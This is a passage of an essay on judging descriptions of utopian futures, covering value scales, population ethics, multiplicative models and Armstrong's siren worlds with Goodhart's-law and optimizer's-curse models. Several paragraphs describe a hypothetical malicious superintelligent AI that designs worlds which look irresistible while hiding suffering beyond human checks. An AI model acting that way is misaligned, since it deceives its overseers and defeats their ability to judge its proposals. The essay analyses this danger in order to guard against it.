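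The length of each life also matters, and the paragraph doesn't mention it. Suppose a year of wonderful life is worth 1 unit of welfare and the critical level is 15 units per life. One person who lives 80 years adds 65 units of value. Eighty beings who live a year each, perhaps digital minds created for a single task, subtract 1,120 units, although both populations have 80 wonderful years in total.

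The paragraph rules out much suffering among digital minds, but humans could still own them, and their lives could be much worse than they might have been. If they outnumber people by a hundred to one, nearly every mind in the utopia could have a life barely above neutral. Owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and switching them off may amount to death on an enormous scale. Giving them full rights isn't safe either, because they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

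A mistaken theory of welfare is harder to notice. Money, health and education usually make people happier, help them get what they want and give them access to knowledge and friendship, so the main theories of welfare mostly give the same advice today. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an advanced civilisation could separate these goods by designing minds that feel bliss, as Nozick's machine users might, but know nothing and have no friends. An objective-list theorist would think that a future full of such minds had lost almost everything of value, while a hedonist might think that a future of artists and scholars wasted resources. Our intuitions about welfare prepare us poorly for this choice because they come from ordinary lives, in which the theories rarely conflict.

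The last mistake is to accept too much suffering in exchange for happiness or freedom. How serious this is depends on how much weight suffering deserves. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Suppose the weight is 10, happy people have welfare of +80, and sufferers have welfare of −100. The utopia then loses half its value only if nearly 4% of its people suffer that badly. That would be 4 billion people, too many for the suffering to count as minimal. For human beings, this mistake is therefore serious mainly on views like the pessimism Crisp defends, on which no amount of happiness makes up for an hour of torture.

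Animals are a bigger problem, because the paragraph describes both a natural paradise and minimal animal suffering. Wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another. A reader has to imagine a very different kind of nature or interpret "minimal" loosely, and readers who choose differently will be judging different futures.

### Measuring value with a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how far a future falls short on a scale where near-term extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Any other future has the value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction gives it a value of 0.8. Moorhouse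 and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

The scale concerns which prospect is better, not which one someone should choose. A person could think the gamble better and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of the essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble. The gamble has one chance in ten of leading to the very best kind of future, and otherwise humanity dies out within a few centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, which implies that it is worth more than a tenth as much as the best-case future. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

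One independent reason to distrust answers to questions like this is that people give extra weight to certainty. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. Someone who judged futures in the same way would prefer common-sense utopia for certain to an 80% chance of the best feasible future, which puts its value above 0.8. They would also prefer a 20% chance of the best feasible future to a 25% chance of common-sense utopia, which puts its value below 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale assumes that preferences never reverse in this way. Asking both questions would show whether a judge's answers fit that assumption.

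Caution on behalf of others could also raise the answers. Participants in the British gambling survey took fewer risks with other people's satisfaction than with their own, and here everyone's survival is at stake. People might remain cautious even if told to judge only which prospect is better.

At the other end of the scale, a utopia around one of the 10²² stars that our descendants could affect might be worth about one part in 10²² on the total view. Nobody has an intuitive feel for the difference between a chance that small and one in a billion. People also tend to treat tiny chances as larger than they are, which makes the gamble look better and the certain future look worse.

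The zero point also needs more detail. A commenter on the summary points out that extinction could be violent, or could follow a billion pleasant years, and these outcomes aren't equally good. The reply accepts this and says the definition should at least have specified near-term extinction.

A judge may also have no single answer. Suppose someone prefers common-sense utopia when the gamble's chance of success is below 30%, prefers the gamble when it is above 90%, and thinks neither is better in between. They aren't indifferent in the middle range, because raising the chance from 50% to 55% improves the gamble without making it better than the utopia. For this person, the value of common-sense utopia is the whole range from 0.3 to 0.9, and there is no definite answer to whether it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the assumption that all prospects are comparable "very substantive"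 and leave its plausibility to further work. They cite Erik Carlson's proof that some views with incomparable options still allow measurement, but the proof doesn't give this judge a single number.

Others will refuse every gamble that includes extinction. The scale would then give common-sense utopia the same value as the best feasible future, even if they think the best feasible future is much better. Someone who thinks extinction is better than any future containing torture also can't place common-sense utopia between 0 and 1 if it contains any torture, because they would value it below 0.

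### An alternative nobody can picture

Even someone with none of these difficulties would have to compare a described future with an undescribed one, because we know nothing about the best feasible future except its percentile.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete utopias have specific, human-scale details, and usually resemble our own lives with the problems removed and more of the best parts. He worries that they are too small and familiar. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have overlooked nearly everything else about human life.

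Sublime utopias emphasise how far the future is beyond our understanding. They avoid the apes' mistake, but can lose all content and emotional appeal. Carlsmith compares them to a heaven of eternal union with God, which is harder to get excited about than a heaven where you see your family again.

Common-sense utopia is mostly concrete, while the best feasible future is sublime and unknown. A judge who finds that future empty will rate common-sense utopia highly, and one who imagines it as unlimited bliss will rate common-sense utopia low, though neither has learned anything about what the best feasible future contains.

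Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of our lives and imagining much more in the same direction. He compares the difference between a repaired version of our world and the best possible future to the difference between being asleep and being awake. Human brains use about 20 watts and are nowhere near the physical limits, so he expects other minds could have far better experiences.

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite similar evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In a survey they also cite, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit the two writers were probably exaggerating. Intensity also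 isn't the same as value, and Carlsmith himself notes that people struggle to remember what such moments were like.

Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, it is probably because humans don't or can't value things so different from what we have now. In that case, common-sense utopia could be close to the best future by human standards even if physics allowed much stranger and more intense experiences.

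Moorhouse and MacAskill also have a psychological explanation for why eutopia seems within reach. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one particular thing, such as a better job. Once they get it, they notice what else is missing. We might similarly overrate a future without war or poverty because it is just about attainable, and if we lived there long enough to get used to it, we would see how much better things could be.

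This is an analogy, and they offer no experiment to support it. Later dissatisfaction also doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong. Someone who gets the job and starts wanting another may have been right that it would make their life nearly as good as possible, and may now be taking it for granted. Contentment doesn't prove the estimate was right either, since Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could redesign their own preferences to be satisfied with mediocre lives.

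### One low score among six

A simple model shows how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. It multiplies the future's scores, each between 0 and 1, for features such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the third score to 0.9 would increase the average to 0.93 and the product to 0.64.

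Another version has five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a product of only about 0.034.

For this example, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future at about 0.48, the 99.9th percentile, although their definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. A mostly great future needs more than half the value of the best feasible one, so about 1.5% of futures in the model qualify with the lower figure and 0.6% with the higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that mostly great futures are a narrow target if fewer than roughly 1% of futures qualify, so their conclusion that the target is narrow holds in this model only under their own definition.

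A commenter on the summary asks whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model it does, because a perfect future would be worth over 1.5 times as much as the "best feasible" one.

The results depend much more on the assumptions that the scores are independent and should be multiplied. The table shows the results when we change these assumptions but keep the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile.

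| How the five scores combine | Average value, relative to the best feasible future | Mostly great futures | Near-best futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Multiplied, all five equal | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Averaged, independent | 55% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Averaged, all five equal | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Near-best futures are uncommon in every row, so this part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion holds with or without multiplication. Whether most futures lose most of their potential value depends on multiplication.

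Real scores are probably neither independent nor equal. Another commenter on the summary suggests that better knowledge, bargaining and greater wealth could lead a society to get many things right together. The commenter also argues that if value depends on a great many factors, improving one achieves little, because the others will still be wrong. MacAskill replies that this is true for a hundred factors but may not be for five. With five independent scores, making one perfect doubles the average product from about 3% to 6%. With a hundred, the average also doubles, but only to about 10⁻³⁰.

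The number of factors is partly a choice. If we split equality into equality of wealth and equality of power, and score each independently, the average product halves even though the futures haven't changed. The essay discusses about thirteen issues that a society could get wrong. Treating each as an independent factor makes the average product about one in 8,000, but all thirteen matter on only a few moral views.

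Whether to multiply is a moral question that can't be settled with the model. On the total view, it is right to multiply the number of people by their average welfare, since a future with no people has no value, however well they would have lived. Multiplication is much less obviously right for other pairs of features. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of ideal because it lacks diversity. But someone could agree that this future lacks something and still think it has most of what matters.

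Averaging the scores isn't right either, because a future that scores 0 for happiness and 1 for the four other features would be worth 0.8. A compromise is to multiply the happiness score by a second number, which starts at 0.6 and rises by up to 0.1 for each of the other four features. A future with a happiness score of 0.95 is then worth 0.57 if the other four features all score 0. An easygoing liberal might use a similar formula with freedom as a second essential feature.

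Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a flawed future to a person who has everything except good health. They suggest that severe depression or chronic pain could bring an otherwise excellent life closer to an average one. But Walasek and colleagues found that people greatly overestimate how much health problems reduce life satisfaction. The analogy relies on this kind of judgement, though someone who thinks welfare is more than satisfaction could still defend the analogy.

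None of the rules allows for futures worse than extinction, because the lowest possible score is 0. In the multiplicative version, a future where everyone is in agony has the same value as an empty planet.

How far we can trust a summary description also depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose a paragraph describes a future that scores 0.95 on each of three features but leaves out two others. If we average the five scores, the future is worth between 0.57 and 0.97, so we have learned quite a lot from the paragraph. If we multiply them, it is worth between 0 and 0.86, and a zero on either missing feature would make the whole future worth nothing.

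### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it regards many of the likely futures as close in value to the best, and "fussy" if it regards only a narrow range of futures as that good. They assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. They argue more systematically that most plausible views are fussy.

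On the total view and others like it, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value. So a mostly great future must use most of the available galaxies for something close to the most valuable purpose. Hardly any futures would do that unless somebody aimed for it.

The alternative is to put an upper limit on value. Limiting the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe probably contains so many other civilisations that humans can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range even a curved function is almost a straight line. An easygoing view therefore needs to limit the value of the difference humanity makes.

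How such a view treats bad things also matters. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future, counted in common-sense utopias, and *b* the amount of bad on the same scale. Suppose the value of the good is *g*/(*g* + 1), which is 0.5 for one common-sense utopia and approaches 1 as more are added. If we calculate the disvalue of the bad the same way, as *b*/(*b* + 1), and subtract it, then a civilisation with 10²² good stars and one star as bad as a common-sense utopia is good is worth about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The single bad star halves the civilisation's value, so on this view it is extremely important to eliminate even very rare bad things.

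If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one bad star hardly matters and the view is easygoing. But suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness. This future is worth 0, the same as extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia raises it to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could matter so much. They add that views of this kind tend to favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad a future can be. For example, a 1% chance of a future worth −1,000 outweighs a 99% chance of the best one.

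A commenter proposes multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star then barely changes the result, so the problem of the tiny change disappears. MacAskill agrees, and says this is a variable-value view, first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But he objects that it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive. The commenter accepts that these are important weaknesses.

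These arguments show that easygoing views have serious problems, but fussy views do too. On the total view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people will find that at least as hard to accept as the example with a million galaxies. Every theory of population ethics has implications that seem wrong, so the problems with easygoing views can't by themselves show that a fussy view is true.

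Someone unsure which view is right might average the values that different views assign. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, two views with an upper limit on value give common-sense utopia 0.8, and a view without one gives it 0.0001. A person equally confident in all three gets an average of 0.53, which makes the utopia mostly great. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which they call an arbitrary choice.

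The decision can depend on how the views are compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a cautious plan and an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is far better on the method above and slightly better on a second, but the ambitious plan is far better on a third.

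### The case for a happy, free world

In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes some coherent views under which a great future is easier to reach. A person might care mainly about their own part of the universe and ask only that the rest avoid anything morally repugnant. Or what they value might require few resources by the standards of those who control the rest, so both sides could get what they want through trade. Moorhouse thinks these views are weaker than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

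The first position is close to how participants in the population studies answered, and calling them scope-insensitive assumes, without showing, that size matters. But an easygoing judge still has to deal with the other flaws. Someone who doesn't mind that the utopia is small may object strongly if it includes billions of digital minds owned by people, which the paragraph doesn't rule out.

Moorhouse also acknowledges a "missing mood" in describing futures as fractions of the best one. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could be wildly better than today's world, and all its joy and freedom would be real, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. So people who read the description of common-sense utopia and call it wonderful may be right, even if its value on the scale is close to 0.

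Another participant in the thread questions the focus on near-best futures, suggesting that steady improvement may be wiser if humanity will probably miss such a small target. Moorhouse replies that making great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for doing the most good, and that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that both approaches will recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. The participant answers with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Then people would need to know whether common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 or 0.0001 before deciding whether to settle for it.

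## Futures selected because they look good

Karnofsky chose the most appealing visions of utopia he could find before he asked anyone to rate them. That was a small search, and a much larger one would change the judge's task. If someone searches a million possible futures for the one a judge will like most, the result depends partly on the judge's mistakes, because a future can be chosen because it is good or because it is easy to overrate. Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, described this danger in the online essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014).

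### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong imagines a malicious, superintelligent AI that designs future worlds and shows them to people, along with a plan for bringing each one about. If people approve of a world, the plan goes ahead. The AI's makers have forced it to be honest about everything except its choice of worlds, but it can still do enormous harm by designing a siren world, which looks irresistible and hides terrible suffering. Even careful checks and follow-up questions are far simpler than a whole universe, so there is plenty of room for misery where nobody will look. Armstrong pictures himself studying such a world for years and feeling that he understands goodness more and more.

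The argument doesn't depend on an AI designing the siren world. Any siren world an AI could design is a possible future, so a search through all possible futures would eventually find it. Armstrong considers the reply that siren worlds must be rare, because they need both the misery and the machinery to hide it, and being happy is easier than faking happiness. He accepts that genuinely good worlds may outnumber them.

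Armstrong thinks the greater danger is a marketing world, which nobody designed to deceive and which ranks first simply because the search ranks worlds by how good they look. Such a world may be bad because looking good uses up effort that could have gone into being good. Really happy people, for example, don't spend their days showing their happiness to possible observers. Armstrong compares a ruler who leaves happy people alone with one who controls human-like puppets, and the second will find it easier to impress an outside observer because he can make the puppets show any feeling.

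A search for the future that best fits "No one suffers and people are generally satisfied with their lives" could go wrong in the same way. If the searcher measures satisfaction with a survey, the winner might be a society that punishes anyone who answers less than 10. More checks wouldn't necessarily help, because a searcher who filters worlds by a summary, then a detailed report, then a personal inspection will select the world that does best at passing all three, which may not be the one that best fits the description.

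### Searching less

Armstrong proposes picking at random from the acceptable worlds instead of searching for the best-looking one. A world is acceptable if a judge would describe it as "really great". Siren and marketing worlds would pass this test too, but he expects them to be so rare that a random pick would almost certainly miss them.

He illustrates this in the comments with made-up numbers. Suppose that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10¹⁰¹ worlds will contain about ten acceptable ones, and the chance that it contains a siren or marketing world is only one in 10¹⁹. The judge can safely take the best-looking world in that sample. A sample of 10¹²¹ worlds would contain about ten siren or marketing worlds, and the best-looking world would be one of them.

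A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world found, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With his numbers, the chance of picking a siren or marketing world is then about one in 10²⁰, however many worlds there are to search. He also suggested considering only realistic futures. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to about 34 million (2²⁵) futures, which is probably too few to include a marketing world.

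The argument depends on the real proportions, which nobody knows. Another commenter points out that failed attempts to build a good world may look much like successful ones and be more common. If so, most worlds that pass the test are bad, and picking one of them at random is no safer than picking the best-looking one.

### The best-looking of a million futures

A simple model illustrates the effect of selection when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. In this model, a future's judged value is its true value plus the judge's error. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Judged value then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.86, so the best-looking of a million futures has an average judged value of about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9.

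On average, only half of that judged value is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a general formula for normal distributions. If true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the expected true value of a future with a very high judged value is (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times that judged value. Here *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, so the fraction is ½ and the expected true value is 3.4. The future judged best out of a million is usually both very good and very overrated.

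The judge will therefore be disappointed by about 3.4 points on average, even though their errors average zero across all the futures. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse with more options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if all the options are equally good, the best-looking of three disappoints by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error and the best-looking of 30 by about two. Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their paper on the curse that the disappointment is smaller when some options are much better than others.

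But the choice is still excellent. A true value of 3.4 is better than all but about three futures in 10,000, and a future judged at 6.9 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being worse than average. A judge who made no errors would get only 4.86. Searching further also helps, since the best-looking of a billion futures has an expected true value of about 4.3. In this model, the judge should expect the chosen future to be worse than it looks but has no reason to search less.

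A judge can correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking every judged value toward the average. This can change the ranking if some descriptions are vaguer than others, because values judged with larger errors should shrink more. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for a vague description and 0.5 for a detailed one. A judged value of 6 for the vague future then shrinks to 1.2, while a judged value of 3 for the detailed one shrinks only to 2.4, so the detailed future is the better choice. The correction requires knowing how widely true values vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that judges usually assume a wider spread than the real one, so some of the bias remains.

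### When selection does harm

The result changes if the judge sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose the error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, so on ordinary futures this judge is slightly more accurate than the one above. But their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The largest of a million errors will typically be over 100, while the highest true value will be about 5. The best-looking future is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its expected true value is 0.04, barely above average. Choosing from only ten futures works better than choosing from a million, because the best-looking of ten has an expected true value of about 1.1.

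El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, judged and true value become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and stricter selection gives worse results. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive if judged and true value have an overall correlation of 0.9, or more strictly than the top 14% if the correlation is 0.99. A judge can therefore be very accurate in general and still be bad at identifying the best future.

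Judgements of whole futures could easily have errors like this. If a judge makes many small mistakes, they partly cancel out and the total error will be roughly normally distributed. But on the total view, overlooking a trillion suffering animals is a far larger error than thinking that people's welfare is +60 when it is really +50.

If judges' errors are independent of true value, the future that judges rate highest will on average be at least as good as one picked at random, however large the errors are. This is because a higher true value always improves a future's chance of being rated highest. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the futures that judges overrate tend to be bad ones.

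This can happen when a described feature and an undescribed one compete for the same resources. A commenter on Armstrong's later post *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example. Suppose the described feature is comfort, the undescribed one is freedom, and each unit of freedom is worth two units of comfort. A society can have at most 20 units of the two combined.

| | Comfort | Freedom | True value |
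|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| All resources in use | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Greatest possible comfort | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A judge who sees only comfort will prefer the last society, although it is worse than the first. Up to 10 units, more comfort makes society better, so the judge has no reason from experience to expect that adding more could make it worse. Beyond that, each extra unit of comfort removes a unit of freedom. However, if freedom were worth only half as much as comfort, the true values of the three societies would be 7, 15 and 20, and the judge would be right to choose the last. The judge's choice is therefore harmful only if the feature left out of the description is worth more than the one included.

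Siren worlds are a more extreme case, in which the worst futures are the most likely to be hugely overrated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst futures. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected future falls without limit.

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are large and have a strong negative correlation with true value. The next table gives expected true values. In its last row, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value, so Majka and El-Mhamdi's fraction is −¼.

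| Judge's errors | Best-looking of ten | Random future judged above 4 | Best-looking of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of true value | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Normal, larger for worse futures | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.7 |

The judge in the last row tends to rate bad futures above good ones, so they would also do badly on ordinary futures. Armstrong worries about people whose judgement is sound in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones, so that row doesn't represent his argument. A better explanation of such failures, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, is that worlds with extreme scores may be very different from the ordinary worlds where the score was a good guide.

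### The dispute over the top-ranked world

A commenter on Armstrong's essay objects that he claims more than he shows, because the best-looking world can be good even if it is probably not the best one. Lowering the standard for how good a world must look lets in worse worlds as well as better ones. If judged and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the best-looking one will on average be as good as any other. Since people try to judge worlds by how good they are, it should be somewhat better.

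Armstrong agrees that different peaks don't prove his case, and says this is why he also argued that marketing worlds divert effort from what matters. If you look for the world with the most bananas, he says, you will probably find one with no apples.

Another commenter replies that the things we value tend to come together. Someone who asks for a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without asking for it, and a society with very few abortions would probably also have little poverty and few unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answers that a world can have few abortions and much else that is good, but the world with the fewest abortions is one where nobody conceives, perhaps because there are no people. The commenter is right about moderate improvements and Armstrong is right about extremes, as in the example of comfort and freedom, where a society can increase comfort without reducing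 freedom until it runs out of spare resources.

The objection to Armstrong works if errors are normal and independent of true value, as in the first row of the table, where the best-looking of a million futures is better than a random future judged above 4. The objection fails if the errors have heavy tails, as in the second row, where the random future is much better. So Armstrong can show that a limited search can be safer without assuming siren worlds, or any conflict between looking good and being good, as long as judges occasionally make enormous mistakes.

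His stronger claim, that the winner may well be terrible, requires either that looking good comes at the expense of something important or that bad worlds are the easiest to overrate. Armstrong makes a similar point himself in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Aiming at a stand-in for what you want trivially gets you less than aiming at the thing itself, but it doesn't follow that this does harm. Someone who holds the total view and picks the future that is best for the worst off might get even more total welfare than they expected. To predict harm, we have to know something about human values.

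One commenter gives a reason to expect harm when choosing among very good futures. A world gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, but exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. Beyond some point, the easiest way to raise a world's rating will be to fool the judge. This is plausible, though the commenter adds that the resulting world could still be very good.

Limited search also assumes that the worlds being searched are likely to contain what people value, even when the description omits it. If a description leaves out freedom, a random world that fits it is not especially likely to contain any. Armstrong's 34 million realistic futures are more promising because they result from human decisions, and people usually care about freedom whether or not the description mentions it. The commenter who raised the main objection suggests that this, rather than the smaller number of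 worlds, may make such a search safer. Years later, someone asked whether careful modelling of our uncertainty would remove most of the problem. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought that some caution about optimising might still be useful.

### What would help a judge

A judge could ask about features the description leaves out. In the example above, a single question about freedom would expose the last society. Questions work best if the judge chooses them after the search ends, because the searcher can't then have picked a future for how well it answers them. Suppose twenty undescribed features matter and one of them is terrible. A judge who asks about five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If five of the twenty are terrible, the chance of finding at least one rises to 81%.

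The answers have to be true and about the feature itself. If the search was for futures where people say they are happy, a report that everyone says so is weak evidence that they are. Judges also can't ask about something that has never occurred to them, and they may not recognise a wrong when they hear about it, as the Athenian example in the last section suggests. If they reject a future because of a bad answer and order a new search, the searcher can select for a good answer to that question next time, so the judges will need new questions.

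Independent descriptions of the same future also help. Suppose two people each describe every future without seeing the other's work, so that the judge's errors from the two descriptions are independent. If the judge picks the best-looking of a million futures from one set of descriptions, the winner's judged value will average 6.9 from that set but only 3.4 from the other. The gap shows, before anyone acts on the choice, how far the winner is likely to fall short of its first judged value. If the judge averages the two judged values for every future before choosing, the winner's expected true value rises from 3.4 to 4.0.

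This works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If all the descriptions share half the error variance, for example because no describer mentions animals, even an unlimited number of descriptions would get the judge no further than 4.0. A designer who deceives one describer may also deceive the rest. And if the searcher can see every description, the search will favour futures that look good in all of them, so it is worth withholding at least one. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposes something similar for the judge's criteria, which is to tell the searcher only half of them and then check how often the winning futures meet the other half. If they rarely do, futures that meet all the known criteria probably also fail some criteria that nobody has thought of.

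Finally, judges can decide in advance what counts as good enough and take the first future that meets the standard. In the model with normal errors, about one future in 430 has a judged value above 4. Taking the first one gives an expected true value of 2.2, which is 1.2 less than choosing the best-looking of a million. With the heavy-tailed errors, the same rule gives 1.1, compared with 0.04 for choosing the best-looking of a million. A judge who doesn't know which kind of errors they make and uses this rule therefore accepts a moderate loss if the errors are normal, in return for protection against choosing a future only because of an enormous mistake.

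The standard for an acceptable future has to stay fixed, because a judge who raises it whenever something better turns up is back to looking for the best. It also can't start too high, since the futures that meet an extremely demanding standard may be mostly the ones that judges overrate. Even a fixed, moderate standard gives no protection if a deceiver decides what the judge sees, because the first acceptable future can then be a siren world. Armstrong concedes that with his malicious AI, settling for good enough would be at least as dangerous as looking for the best.
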